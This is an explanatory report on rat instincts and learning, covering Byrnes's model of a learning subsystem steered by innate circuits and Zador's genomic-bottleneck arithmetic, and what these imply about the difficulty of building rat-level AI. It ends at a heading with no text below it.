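# Animal instincts, machine-learned substitutes, and the difficulty of building a rat-level intelligence

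## The question and the terms it uses

The Norway rat (*Rattus norvegicus*), the ancestor of the laboratory rat, lives almost everywhere on land except deserts, tundra and polar ice. It learns its way around places no earlier rat has seen, and it hides, digs, mates and raises young without being taught. People often describe such an animal as a general learner guided by many instincts. A general learner uses a single method to learn unrelated skills from experience, while instincts are behaviours supplied by evolution. Some people in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the learner would be easier to build than the instincts. This description of the rat may be wrong. Even if it is right, engineers might be able to produce the instincts without writing them out, for instance by training separate models and joining them together.

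### One night, sorted

A wild rat leaves her burrow after dark and runs with her whiskers and fur touching the wall, avoiding open and well-lit ground. When she finds a food she has never eaten, she eats only a little. She sniffs the mouth and fur of another rat from her colony and develops a liking for whatever that rat ate. Modlinska and Pisula (2020), in *The Norway rat, from an obnoxious pest to a laboratory pet*, describe all of this as normal for the species. Later she opens a feed box with a trick she has learned, something large rushes at her, and she bolts home by a shorter route than the one she came by.

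Burrowing is the clearest example of unlearned behaviour. In *Species Specific Behavioural Patterns (Digging and Swimming) and Reaction to Novel Objects*, Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula (2012) kept six rats from the first two cage-bred generations of a wild line alone in separate tanks of soil for six days. Each rat dug connected tunnels with at least two exits and moved its nest into them. Only two of six Wistar rats, a common laboratory strain, dug a tunnel that covered the whole body. Some wild-line rats also swam and dived when given the chance, although none had encountered open water before.

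Rats can also learn tasks that nothing in their ancestry prepares them for. *Experimental evidence for social learning in semi-natural, wild-type Norway rats* (Engelhardt, Vasoya and Taborsky, 2025) describes a feed box whose lid rises when a rat sits on the far end of a seesaw. The rats that the experimenters trained needed 19 to 26 sessions to learn to open it. Of 24 untrained rats living in colonies with the box, 17 learned to open it, and they learned sooner in colonies with four trained companions than in colonies with none, though with only six colonies the size of that effect is very uncertain. Six rats, some of them trained, found they could skip the seesaw and lift the lid directly.

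Most of what a rat does in a night is partly innate and partly learned. A rat starts out wary of new food, eats more if nothing bad follows, and avoids the food if sickness comes within about six hours. The wariness and the tendency to link sickness with food are innate, but each rat has to learn which foods are safe. Nemati (2015) also describes an innate tendency to return to a safe starting point after each excursion, often by a shortcut. The rat still has to learn where its own burrow is.

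This sorting is less certain than it looks. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning*, cites fox urine as a smell that rats innately avoid. But when Stryjek, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2018), in *Wild Norway Rats Do Not Avoid Predator Scents When Collecting Food*, put nine predator odours next to food in a place that a free-living colony knew well, the rats did not stay away. Wariness of new food can also disappear. Modlinska and Stryjek (2016), in *Food Neophobia in Wild Rats (Rattus norvegicus) Inhabiting a Changeable Environment*, found none in farm rats whose food supply kept changing. Perhaps rats have these reactions, but familiar ground or constant novelty suppresses them. Either way, a fixed rule that rats fear foxes would not reproduce their behaviour.

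Experts have also misjudged whether behaviours are innate or learned. The psychologist Donald Hebb concluded from his doctoral work that rats perceive simple shapes innately. As *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* recounts, he later went back to his data and saw that rats reared in the dark had taken an average of 129 trials, compared with 20 for the controls.

### The terms

"Instinct" is the hardest of the terms to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), scientists have never agreed on a definition. Darwin, in a passage reprinted in *Darwin's Other Dilemmas and the Theoretical Roots of Emotional Connection*, gave only a description. He called an action instinctive when many individuals perform it alike, without experience and without knowing its purpose. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen,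 founders of the biological study of behaviour, wanted a testable definition. In their early work, an innate behaviour was constant in form, typical of the species, and developed even in animals that were isolated or had no chance to practise it. The deprivation experiment tests for such behaviour. The experimenter withholds the chance to learn a behaviour and sees whether it appears anyway.

The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that such an experiment only rules out the factors it controls for. A rat reared without soil has still walked, scrabbled and gnawed, and any of these might help it learn to dig. Tinbergen later accepted this objection. A behaviour shaped by evolution may also still be learned, and *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* treats the inference that it is not learned as highly unreliable.

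This report therefore uses a modest definition of an instinct, as a behaviour, preference or reaction that develops reliably in a species without teaching and without practice for its purpose. The phrase "for its purpose" means that the cage-bred burrowers count, even if their earlier scrabbling helped, because they had not practised building burrows. It also allows for the many behaviours that, according to *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?*, combine inherited motivation with learned refinement.

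The remaining terms come mostly from machine learning, and one family of experiments illustrates nearly all of them. In these experiments, a hungry rat leaves a nest, crosses an arena and tries to take a food pellet while a robot predator surges at it.

A policy is the mapping from what an agent senses to what it does, such as approaching a chocolate pellet when it sees one. Reinforcement learning is training that adjusts the policy so that the agent obtains more of a numerical reward. *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics* reports that rats reliably chose chocolate pellets over plain ones until a robot began to surge whenever they went for the chocolate. They then shifted towards the plain pellets. In reinforcement learning terms, the expected reward of going for the chocolate had fallen, and the policy changed in response. An innate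 reward is a reward signal fixed before this learning starts. A hungry rat doesn't need to be taught that food is good, nor a cold rat that warmth is. Without some signal of this kind, reinforcement learning would have nothing to increase.

A prior is a bias, also present before learning, that makes some solutions easier to reach than others. When a rat falls sick hours after a meal, there are many possible causes, such as a tunnel it visited, a neighbour or the weather. The rat connects the sickness with the taste of what it ate, so it quickly learns to refuse poisons that make it ill. A learner without that prior might eventually learn this too, but it would have many more possible causes to rule out, and each trial could kill it.

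A module is a part of a brain or program that does one job and exchanges limited signals with the rest. The rat's periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain, may contain one. *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats* reports that 22 of 94 recorded cells responded within half a second to the approaching robot and did not respond in sessions without it. This does not establish whether those cells do only that job. An engineer could build a module for the same purpose by hand-coding it, which means writing the rules explicitly ("if a shape ahead grows quickly, run to the nearest cover"). The engineer could instead make a learned module by training a network on thousands of simulated attacks until it fled at the right moments.

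Arbitration is deciding which of several competing behaviours controls the body at a given moment. The four rats in *'Fearful-place' coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network* fetched the pellet every time when the robot was absent and on 3.6% of attempts when it was present. Fleeing usually won, but hunger still affected the rats. They set out for the pellet with pauses, taking about 5.5 seconds on the way instead of 2.7. *The central amygdala modulates distinctive conflict-like behaviors in a naturalistic foraging task* reports that researchers also interpret back-and-forth movement and stretched postures as signs of such conflict. A builder with perfect feeding and fleeing modules would still need a way to arbitrate between them.

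### The claim

The claim about difficulty comes from a reader's comment under a post by Steven Byrnes, who writes on the brain and AI safety. The post, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes argues that a brain circuit can work in a hopelessly complicated way and still do something simple. His example is a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. Decades of research have not fully explained how it works, but it produces a rhythm, which he could write in one line of code.

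Byrnes is most confident of this for the neocortex, the fairly uniform outer sheet of the mammalian brain, which he regards as a learning machine. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he places the instincts (his model separates the two as a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem). If a reaction helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, evolution would keep it, and there might be no simple explanation of what it computes or why.

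The commenter argues that what humans have beyond rat intelligence is probably easier to understand and build than rat intelligence itself. On this view, rat intelligence requires many neural structures, perhaps hundreds or thousands, that natural selection tuned over tens of millions of years for very specific survival behaviours. The human additions cannot be so finely tuned, the commenter reasons, because the same machinery handles so many different subjects.

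This is an interesting conjecture, but little more. The commenter gives no count of instincts, and past attempts to count them disagreed widely. A century ago, psychologists' lists for humans ranged from two to 110. The number depends heavily on how instincts are divided. Caution about food could be one instinct, or there could be separate ones for sampling food, responding to sickness and sniffing a neighbour's breath. The commenter also says the behaviours are ready "right out of the womb", which is wrong for rats. Rat pups are born nearly naked, blind and wholly dependent on their mother. They start leaving the nest at about two weeks and mature sexually at about eleven weeks. Many of their instincts must appear on a schedule, while the pups are already learning, which makes those instincts harder to tell apart from learned behaviour. The subtraction is also inexact because, as a reply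 to the comment points out, people have social instincts that rats lack.

### Three questions that get run together

Does a rat's brain divide into a learner and a set of instincts? Can a programmer write the instincts down as rules? Could separately trained models do what the instincts do? These questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as one.

The division could be real and hand-coding could still be easy, if most instincts turned out to be like the crustacean rhythm, a messy mechanism with simple output. Hand-coding could also be hopeless for a reaction that helps in 500 situations and harms in 499, while a network trained in enough of those situations might learn it without a specification, which evolution also lacked. An engineer can divide a machine into a learner and modules whether or not any brain is built that way, so evidence against the division in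 rats would not show that such a machine must fail.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* compares two opposing traditions on this division and favours the second. According to evolved modularity, associated with Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs, each of which evolved for a problem such as foraging, choosing a mate or watching for predators. Learning mostly adjusts these programs. According to the universal-learner hypothesis, nearly every significant mental skill comes from one general learning method. The innate parts are the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial architecture that acts as a prior, and "a small library of simple innate circuits".

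The best-known evidence for the universal learner is an experiment from 2000 in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted ferrets' visual pathways into the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex developed features typical of visual cortex and supported sight, though not quite as well as normal visual cortex does. This is good evidence about the cortex, but it has little bearing on the brainstem and hypothalamus, where Byrnes puts the instincts. Both camps allow some learning and some innate circuits, so they disagree mostly about how much of each there is. The difficulty of building a rat-level intelligence depends heavily on how small that "small library" is and how simple its circuits are.

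### Three machines one might mean

Estimates of difficulty also depend on which machine a person has in mind.

One possible target is a behavioural replica, a machine that acts as a rat does. *Synthetic Neuroscience*, a proposal to build simplified brain models that must behave as a real animal would, has a similar aim. A replica needs all the instincts, including scent marking, play-fighting, courtship and a mother's defence of her nest, and they must fail where a rat's do. It must also copy a particular kind of rat. When Stryjek, Modlińska and Pisula set a baited trap in the burrowing tank, all six Wistar rats entered within seven minutes, but only two of the six wild-type rats entered within a week.

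The commenter's long list matters most if the goal is a replica. Byrnes similarly argues that it is feasible to explain how a microscopic worm's nervous system produces one named behaviour, but not everything that system does for the worm's survival and reproduction, because some quirk may help only once in five generations. For rats, nobody even has a complete list of behaviours. Schweinfurth (2020), in *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, finds it surprising how little researchers know about what rats do in the wild.

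Another target is a functional equal, a machine as capable as a rat at solving a rat's problems. It has to keep itself supplied, avoid harm, find its way home and cope when the habitat changes. It needs the functions of a rat's instincts but not their form, so a low-battery signal may replace hunger. It would probably still need some caution towards unfamiliar things, a tendency to retreat to safety, a way of connecting harm with a cause hours earlier, and a way to arbitrate among all of these. A factory-built machine can skip courtship and nursing, which shortens the commenter's list, possibly by a lot. The term "rat-level intelligence" fits this target best. It means matching a rat across the range of things it does and learns, with a body, in a changing habitat. Solving one maze would not be enough, nor would having as many artificial neurons as a rat has real ones.

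The target that requires the fewest instincts is a flexible learner, which only has to acquire new skills as readily as a rat does. Rats set a respectable standard. *Underestimating the rat's intelligence* (1996) surveys evidence that they can judge time and number, recognise individual people and draw transitive inferences (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). They are also good at exploiting loopholes in tests, so they can pass a test without having the ability it was designed to measure. A machine could match rats' learning without a burrow or predators, and perhaps without a body. It would need an innate reward and some useful priors, but hardly anything else from the commenter's list. How much it would need to have built in as priors is unclear, because a rat that learns a task quickly may owe its speed to a good learning method or to evolved biases.

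## How hard-wired circuits could guide a general learner

What an animal learns depends on more than how well it learns. Byrnes thinks that a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex run roughly similar learning algorithms, yet squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to win status. On his account, this is because hard-wired circuits elsewhere in the brain reward different things, much as one learning program can master either chess or Go depending on which game it is rewarded for winning. He proposes a model of how those circuits could do this, which he presents as what he currently believes, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

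### The two subsystems

The Learning Subsystem contains the cortex, the hippocampus, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum, which together make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Byrnes claims that these parts learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are random and unhelpful to the animal early in life and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. Genes still supply the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring between regions, and settings that differ from region to region, but on this view they supply no ready-made knowledge of hawks or burrows.

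The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares it to "business logic", software engineers' term for code that implements a particular real-world requirement. His example is a hypothetical tax program that attaches a certain form if the customer lives in California or Texas, a rule nobody could work out from general principles. He thinks the genome similarly encodes a long list of specific rules. For example, a cold animal gets goosebumps, and an underfed one feels hungry, finds food more rewarding, grows more slowly, becomes less fertile and feels less pain.

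Instincts may be harder to program than the comparison with business logic suggests. Companies write business logic every day, so the comparison makes instincts look tedious to program but not especially hard. But a tax program reads the customer's state from a labelled field, while an instinct has to start from raw sensation. Byrnes's list includes a rule for an animal that is probably leaning over a precipice, but he leaves the test for that condition as an unspecified set of heuristics. Working out those heuristics could be much of the difficulty.

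The Steering Subsystem sends rewards up to the Learning Subsystem, as well as more specific training signals that indicate what an output should have been. The Learning Subsystem sends down predictions about what is coming, and it also controls voluntary movement. The Steering Subsystem can release hormones or trigger movements without waiting for input from the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes expects this direct control wherever an animal needs a reaction from birth or wherever one mistake could kill it, as when a mouse flees from a looming shadow.

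Experience also changes the Steering Subsystem, but Byrnes compares those changes to a video game tracking a player's health. The game updates a few stored values without learning anything new about the world.

### Why instincts need their own senses

Suppose a young rat's visual cortex learns from scratch. It receives unlabelled input and finds patterns in it, then patterns among those patterns. Eventually a group of neurons may start responding to hawks. Which group depends on the cortex's random starting state and on what the rat has seen. A sibling will have a different group, and a rat that has never seen a hawk may have no such neurons.

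The genome set the rules for wiring her brain before any of this happened, so it could not specify a connection from the hawk neurons to the circuit for running away. For her to flee from the first hawk she meets, some other circuit has to detect it, and that circuit's output has to be in the same place in every rat. Byrnes attributes this detection to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem. It can rely on a crude cue, such as a dark shape expanding in the upper part of the visual field.

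Other senses have a similar duplication. Taste signals go to an area of cortex and also to a nucleus in the brainstem, and smell seems to have a separate, obscure route to the Steering Subsystem. Even in fruit flies, odour signals go to both the mushroom body, which is a learning centre, and the lateral horn. The neuroscientist David Linden has called such double processing an example of clumsy design by evolution. Byrnes disagrees, and says he would put two sensory systems into a machine on purpose. The fixed one provides dependable triggers for innate reactions, while the learned one picks up patterns too specific for evolution to have built in, like the smell of one particular tree.

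The argument is sound if the cortex really does start without fixed content, but it depends on a constraint on genomes that engineers do not share. They can train a network first, find the neurons that respond to hawks, and then connect those neurons to an escape routine. This would work as long as the network did not change. If it kept learning, as a rat does, its internal patterns could shift and those neurons might stop responding to hawks. A separate detector that is trained and then kept fixed would avoid the problem without anyone having to write its rules by hand.

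### How innate reactions attach to learned things

A crude detector for expanding shadows cannot warn a rat about the place where hawks hunt, because no gene specifies that place and the Steering Subsystem has no map. To solve this problem, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he explains by starting with a simpler device.

*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* describes a circuit that learns to predict a supervisor signal. Its output carries the prediction, which it bases on many context signals that may or may not be relevant. Suppose that a golfer often hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later gets hit in the face. The simplest version of the circuit strengthens connections from context signals that tend to fire about 0.3 seconds before the blow. Soon the shout alone makes the golfer flinch. The circuit needs no built-in information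 that shouts matter, because irrelevant signals fail to predict the blow and lose their influence.

Byrnes compares this learned flinch with a hard-wired flinch at any object that rapidly grows larger. The hard-wired flinch works from birth, whereas the animal usually has to be hit a few times before it acquires the learned one. But the learned flinch can be triggered by cues that none of the animal's ancestors met, such as the spot in a certain cave where the animal keeps bumping its head. Byrnes thinks animals have both. He also expects evolution to use this kind of learning wherever possible, because it is faster than reinforcement learning. The supervisor signal specifies what the output should have been, while a bad reward only indicates that something went wrong.

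A Thought Assessor is a predictor of this kind whose context includes whatever the animal is perceiving, remembering or planning. Each predicts a single Steering Subsystem signal. One might predict fleeing, another eating, and another "valence", an overall estimate of how good or bad the current thought is. Byrnes guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and neighbouring structures. The Steering Subsystem can't interpret the cortical activity that represents a particular gap in a wall, but it can use a prediction of fleeing because that prediction always arrives on the same line.

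Animals usually need to predict more than 0.3 seconds ahead, so Byrnes puts the predictor in a loop. When the innate circuits have direct evidence, such as pain or food in the mouth, they override the prediction, and the correct value becomes the training target. The rest of the time, they use the prediction unchanged, and each new prediction becomes the target for the one just before it. This is close to temporal-difference learning in machine learning, and it lets an animal react long before the event.

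Valence then helps determine what the animal does. A plan with good valence persists and controls the muscles, while a bad one gives way to another plan. Valence is also Byrnes's main answer to the problem of arbitration, because it puts hunger and fear on a common scale. The other predictions still matter. An animal that has learned that a very salty liquid is nasty will have a poor valence estimate for approaching it. If the animal then becomes short of salt, the prediction "salt is coming" lets the innate circuits overrule that estimate, even though the animal has never enjoyed the liquid.

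### From one fright to a feared place

An imaginary rat can illustrate how the model would work. She crosses a yard each evening to reach a grain store, passing a drainpipe on the way. One evening, a hawk dives at her near the drainpipe. Her superior colliculus detects the expanding shape and triggers the escape reaction before her cortex has identified anything, and she gets away.

The same alarm also trains a Thought Assessor that predicts fear, by indicating that its output a moment earlier should have been "high". All the context signals active at that moment, including those for the place beside the drainpipe and the smell of wet leaves, gain some power to produce fear.

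A simple rule shows the size of the change. Let fear run from 0 to 1, and suppose that each lesson closes half of the gap between the prediction and its target:

new prediction = old prediction + ½ × (target − old prediction)

If the drainpipe began at 0 and the attack set a target of 1, the prediction is now 0.5. A second attack would raise it to 0.75. (The numbers are made up, and real learning may be faster or slower.)

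The next evening she approaches the drainpipe and there is no hawk. The signals for that place become active, the Thought Assessor predicts fear, and her innate circuits, with no evidence either way, act on the prediction. Her heart speeds up and she hesitates. This fear is now the target for the prediction she made just before, at the corner of the wall, so the fear spreads back along the route. It can spread in one step if a single neural pattern, such as "going to the grain store", stays active for the whole trip. The wet leaves lose their effect because she meets them all over the yard and nothing happens.

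She may learn to avoid the drainpipe without going near it. Recordings from the hippocampus suggest that a rat at a fork in a maze imagines each route in turn. If so, imagining the route past the drainpipe would be enough to produce the prediction of fear, lowering the valence of that plan and making her more likely to take the other route.

The fear can also fade. If she stayed by the drainpipe and nothing happened, some innate circuit would eventually end the alarm, setting a target of 0. One such lesson would lower a prediction of 0.5 to 0.25. Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the therapist David Burns, who as a schoolboy stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about 15 minutes until his fear suddenly vanished. This is only one person's anecdote, but it fits the model. A rat that always avoided the drainpipe would never get the correction, so her fear could last long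 after the hawk had left.

The rats in the robot-predator experiments behaved much like this one, pausing on their way to the pellet. But almost any theory in which animals learn to fear places would predict those pauses, so they are weak evidence for Thought Assessors in particular.

### What a substitute would have to supply

In the drainpipe story, the innate parts detect the attack, make the rat run, and send a signal that trains the rest of her brain. They contain nothing about drainpipes, and they have to be working by the time the hawk arrives. An engineer who wanted to replace this instinct would have to provide a detector, a response, and a reward or training signal, and specify when the mechanism acts.

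A robot with only the detector and the response would flee from every attack but go back to the drainpipe every evening. A robot with only the training signal might learn to avoid the drainpipe, but only if it survived enough attacks first. A robot with all three could still fail if they started working too late.

The detector can be more complicated than a test for a growing shadow. In an Asterisk essay on Byrnes's model, Adam Marblestone gives the example of laughter during play, which both rats and people do. Byrnes believes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger this laughter when there are mild signs of danger, such as another animal's batting or tickling, but no other reason to think the danger is serious. Experimenters have found circuits of this sort in tickled rats. A substitute would have to recognise that combination.

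Sometimes the learner can work out the response for itself. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to judge whether a song is good but not knowing how to sing one, so it has to learn by trial and error. Marblestone describes something similar in real songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Certain dopamine neurons, which carry reward-related signals, respond according to whether each note came closer to the memorised one. The song is partly instinctive even though the bird has to learn every note. A builder who could write a good enough reward might therefore not have to specify the behaviour.

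The songbird also shows why timing matters. When he practises alone, the error signals are sharp, but when he sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress them and his performance stays fixed. Timing matters for newly hatched chicks too, which form a lasting attachment to the most conspicuous moving object they see during a certain period. This is normally their mother, though experimenters have got chicks to attach to a box. The very simple innate detector works because the right object is nearly always there at the right time. If the period never ended, a chick might attach to the next thing that moved past.

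### Could the cortex start with some instincts in place?

Many researchers reject the idea of a cortex that learns from scratch. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives what Byrnes calls a caricatured list of the two sides. He counts Randall O'Reilly and many other modellers of neural networks among his likely supporters. He lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, as opponents, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program. Other opponents compare evolution to "pretraining", which gives a network useful settings that experience then adjusts.

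Byrnes's most specific reply to the objection that evolution had good reason to give the cortex a head start is that parts of the brain mix their inputs at random on a small scale. Large numbers of tiny neurons each combine a few nearby signals, apparently chosen at random. Circuits further along can't use these mixtures until they have learned what each one means, so evolution would have no way to preset those circuits. One critic with a background in neuroscience was willing to accept this for the cerebellum and for fruit flies but doubted it for the cortex, pointing out that neurons in the visual cortex already respond most strongly to lines at particular angles in animals whose eyelids experimenters had kept shut.

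Byrnes asked whether this was still true without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that the eye produces without light. The critic replied that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the visual cortex. So the neurons may have learned their preferences from signals that the body generated for that purpose. If that is right, the two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the animal inherits some of its training data.

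Newborn opossums are a harder case, because after less than two weeks in the womb they climb to their mother's pouch and latch onto one of 13 teats. A commenter on *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* doubted that the hypothalamus and brainstem could control this behavior alone. Byrnes answered that infant rats appear to suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex, and that the climb might only require following a smell and turning at random when blocked. He admitted that the rats are not definitive evidence, since they still had other parts of the Learning Subsystem.

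Byrnes's fallback is that a modest head start would change little, because the brain would still need a learning algorithm, training signals and separate senses for stable innate reactions. This seems right about the overall structure, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to build the learner, because the critic also worried that an animal has too much to learn in too little time without help. Byrnes replies that a network's design can provide that help, rather than its starting content. Convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, begin with random settings but favour patterns among neighbouring pixels, which makes them much better at the job. He is right that a learner can have strong priors and still learn from scratch, but somebody has to find those priors, and his argument does not establish how many a rat has.

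### Is the cortex uniform?

Byrnes also believes that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm, an idea that goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. If one kind of tissue handles vision, movement and planning, the differences between regions presumably come from what each region has learned. Byrnes sees this as a reason to believe in learning from scratch.

The cortex visibly varies from area to area in its number of layers (three in some areas, six or more in others), the thickness of those layers, the shapes of its neurons and the connections between areas. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that three-layered cortex changes gradually into six-layered cortex, which would be strange if the two ran unrelated programs, because the intermediate forms would be useless.

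Critics also point to people who lose one ability and keep the rest, such as those who can no longer recognise faces. They conclude that the cortex contains separate modules, each with its own design. Byrnes suggests that the modules could be running the same algorithm on different inputs, so damage to one would still remove only one ability. Neither the gradual change in layers nor the selective losses can settle the question, because tissue that looks similar could still differ in important ways, and the loss of a single ability doesn't show how the damaged part worked.

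The two-subsystem model does not require the cortex to be uniform. Byrnes says that even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would count as learning from scratch. But that would make an engineer's job much harder, because the learner as well as the instincts would require a long list of special designs. The learner is the easy part of building a rat-level intelligence only if the cortex is fairly uniform or a simpler learner can do the same work.

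### Is this the triune brain again?

The "triune brain" theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s, is wrong. According to this theory, evolution stacked a mammalian "limbic system" on top of a reptilian brain and then put the neocortex on top of both. But the earliest vertebrates, about half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three supposed layers, and the groupings make no sense in terms of function or of how embryos develop.

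Byrnes concedes that his model resembles the triune brain theory, with the Steering Subsystem in place of the reptilian brain, but says his model does not need evolution to have added new layers on top of old ones. On his account, early vertebrates already had a simple learner and simple circuits steering it, and both have grown more elaborate since. The learner has grown more in some lineages than in others. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's and 87% of a person's.

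This addresses the historical objection. Byrnes also traces all motives, including friendship and fairness, to the Steering Subsystem, so his model avoids the popular picture of reason struggling against animal urges. In support, he notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and sociability, as they have for aggression.

### What Marblestone accepts and what he calls unvalidated

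Marblestone has a similar view. In 2016 he proposed that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, each teaching some part of the cortex what the animal needs for its way of life. He argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but neglected the question of which signals should drive learning. He thinks Byrnes's model is a promising answer to that question for the brain.

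Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence. In surveys of the mouse brain, the regions he assigns to steering have a disproportionate variety of cell types. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice meet again. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. The fly finding is the closest to Thought Assessors because it suggests that one learning centre can receive many separate training signals. But it comes from an insect, and it does not show that the compartments learn to predict innate reactions in the way Byrnes proposes.

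Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". In particular, he says Byrnes's proposals about where Thought Assessors fit into the brain's anatomy and how steering circuits produce specific social instincts are not "fully biologically or algorithmically fleshed out". He thinks testing them properly would take very large brain-mapping projects, new research groups, and probably more than a few years.

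## What the size of the genome implies about instinct

Byrnes thinks a rat inherits finished circuits for its innate reactions and an untrained learner for nearly everything else. Zador thinks animals inherit much more working circuitry. In *A critique of pure learning* he argues that animals act competently too soon after birth to have learned how, but that the genome is far too small to list the connections in a mammal's brain. He concludes that the genome must hold compact wiring rules that build circuits that already work. He calls the limit that a small genome puts on inherited wiring the genomic bottleneck.

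### Too little time to learn

Zador's example of machine learning is a system that engineers trained on more than ten million labelled examples to answer questions about pictures. To collect that many answers, a child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months. Many animals have far less time to learn. A squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months of birth, a colt walks within hours, and a spider can hunt straight away. Zador allows that animals may have a better way of learning without labels than any engineers know, but he doubts that even this could work fast enough. He also cites deer mice, which dig the burrows of their own species even when raised by foster mothers of another species.

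Rats fit this argument less well than colts do. Rat pups are born helpless and take weeks to mature, which leaves plenty of time for learning. Even competence at birth doesn't completely rule out learning, because retinal waves may train the visual system before the animal has seen anything.

Zador gives one good example from rats. Place cells in the hippocampus each become active when the animal is in a particular spot, and together they form a map of its surroundings. The map appears when pups first explore an open space outside the nest. In Zador's view, the tendency to form maps is innate, but each map is learned, since the cells respond to different positions whenever the rat enters a new environment.

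### Why evolution leaves anything to learning

Suppose two species perform equally well as adults, but species X is born at 98% of its adult level, while species Y starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. Zador argues that X will outcompete Y because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, turned this idea into a small population model in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). In the model, an individual's risk of dying at each step rises with its error rate. Over several dozen generations, individuals with high innate ability completely replaced those that had to learn everything.

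The result changes if learning leads to a higher adult level, as it may when the environment changes within an animal's lifetime. An animal that eats fruit can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. Shuvaev and colleagues concede that their model doesn't explain why so many mammals are helpless for so long after birth. A rat pup is closer to species Y than to species X, so what a rat gains from learning must outweigh the danger of being helpless for several weeks.

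### The sum for a rat

A genome has ample room to list every connection in a small brain. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them, called synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A table with one bit for each possible connection would take about 91,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

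For the rat, *Genome-to-phenome research in rats* gives the length of the first draft genome as 2.75 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four possible letters, which is 2 bits of information:

2.75 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 5.5 billion bits

A rat's brain has roughly 200 million neurons. Picking out one of them takes log₂(200,000,000), or about 28 bits, so each synapse needs a 28-bit address for the neuron it leads to. If every neuron has 1,000 synapses, the full list comes to:

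200 million neurons × 1,000 synapses × 28 bits = 5.6 trillion bits

That is about 1,000 times what the genome can hold. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, the list would be about 10,000 times too long.

The number of synapses is the least certain input. Zador uses more than 1,000 per neuron for people, and the range here assumes that rats are not very different. Using the genome length from a later and better assembly, 2.78 billion base pairs, would hardly change the answer. Shorter addresses would be enough for neurons that connect mostly to their neighbours. But even at one bit per synapse, the lower estimate would be 36 times the size of the genome, which also has to specify the rest of the rat.

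Zador calculates that specifying the wiring of a human brain would take roughly 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold, a much larger shortfall than for the rat. The human genome is only about a tenth longer than the rat's, but on these figures the human brain has 500 times as many neurons, so a proportionally longer set of inherited instructions can't account for the difference.

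### What the shortfall does and does not prove

The rat genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it could still encode many instincts or complex wiring rules. Its 5.5 billion bits amount to nearly 700 megabytes. If a rat had a thousand instincts and each took 100 kilobytes to specify (both numbers are made up), they would fill about a seventh of that space.

The genome could even list every connection in a small circuit. By the same method, listing the connections in a cluster of 100,000 neurons that connect only to one another, with 1,000 synapses each, would take 1.7 billion bits, less than a third of the genome's capacity. A cluster of two million would take about eight times that capacity. The bottleneck is therefore severe for the cortex but might not matter much for a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes places many of the instincts.

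The calculation also doesn't show what makes up the difference. Compact rules could build a circuit that already works, as Zador believes, or an untrained learner that gets the rest from experience, as Byrnes believes. A short rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, but the calculation doesn't show whether the grid will be good at anything. To exclude learning, Zador needs his argument about early competence, which fits rats less well.

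Counting the bits in the genome may not give a strict upper limit on what a newborn brain contains. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* treats genomic "encoding" as a metaphor, because a gene reliably yields its protein only under normal conditions, and factors outside the genome can change the course of development. A long genome is also not a sign of a rich set of instincts. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of a person's. Zador takes this as a hint that mammals could have had larger genomes and that the limit on genome size may be useful, because it favours general rules over rules that fit only one situation.

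### Compressing a trained network into a small genome

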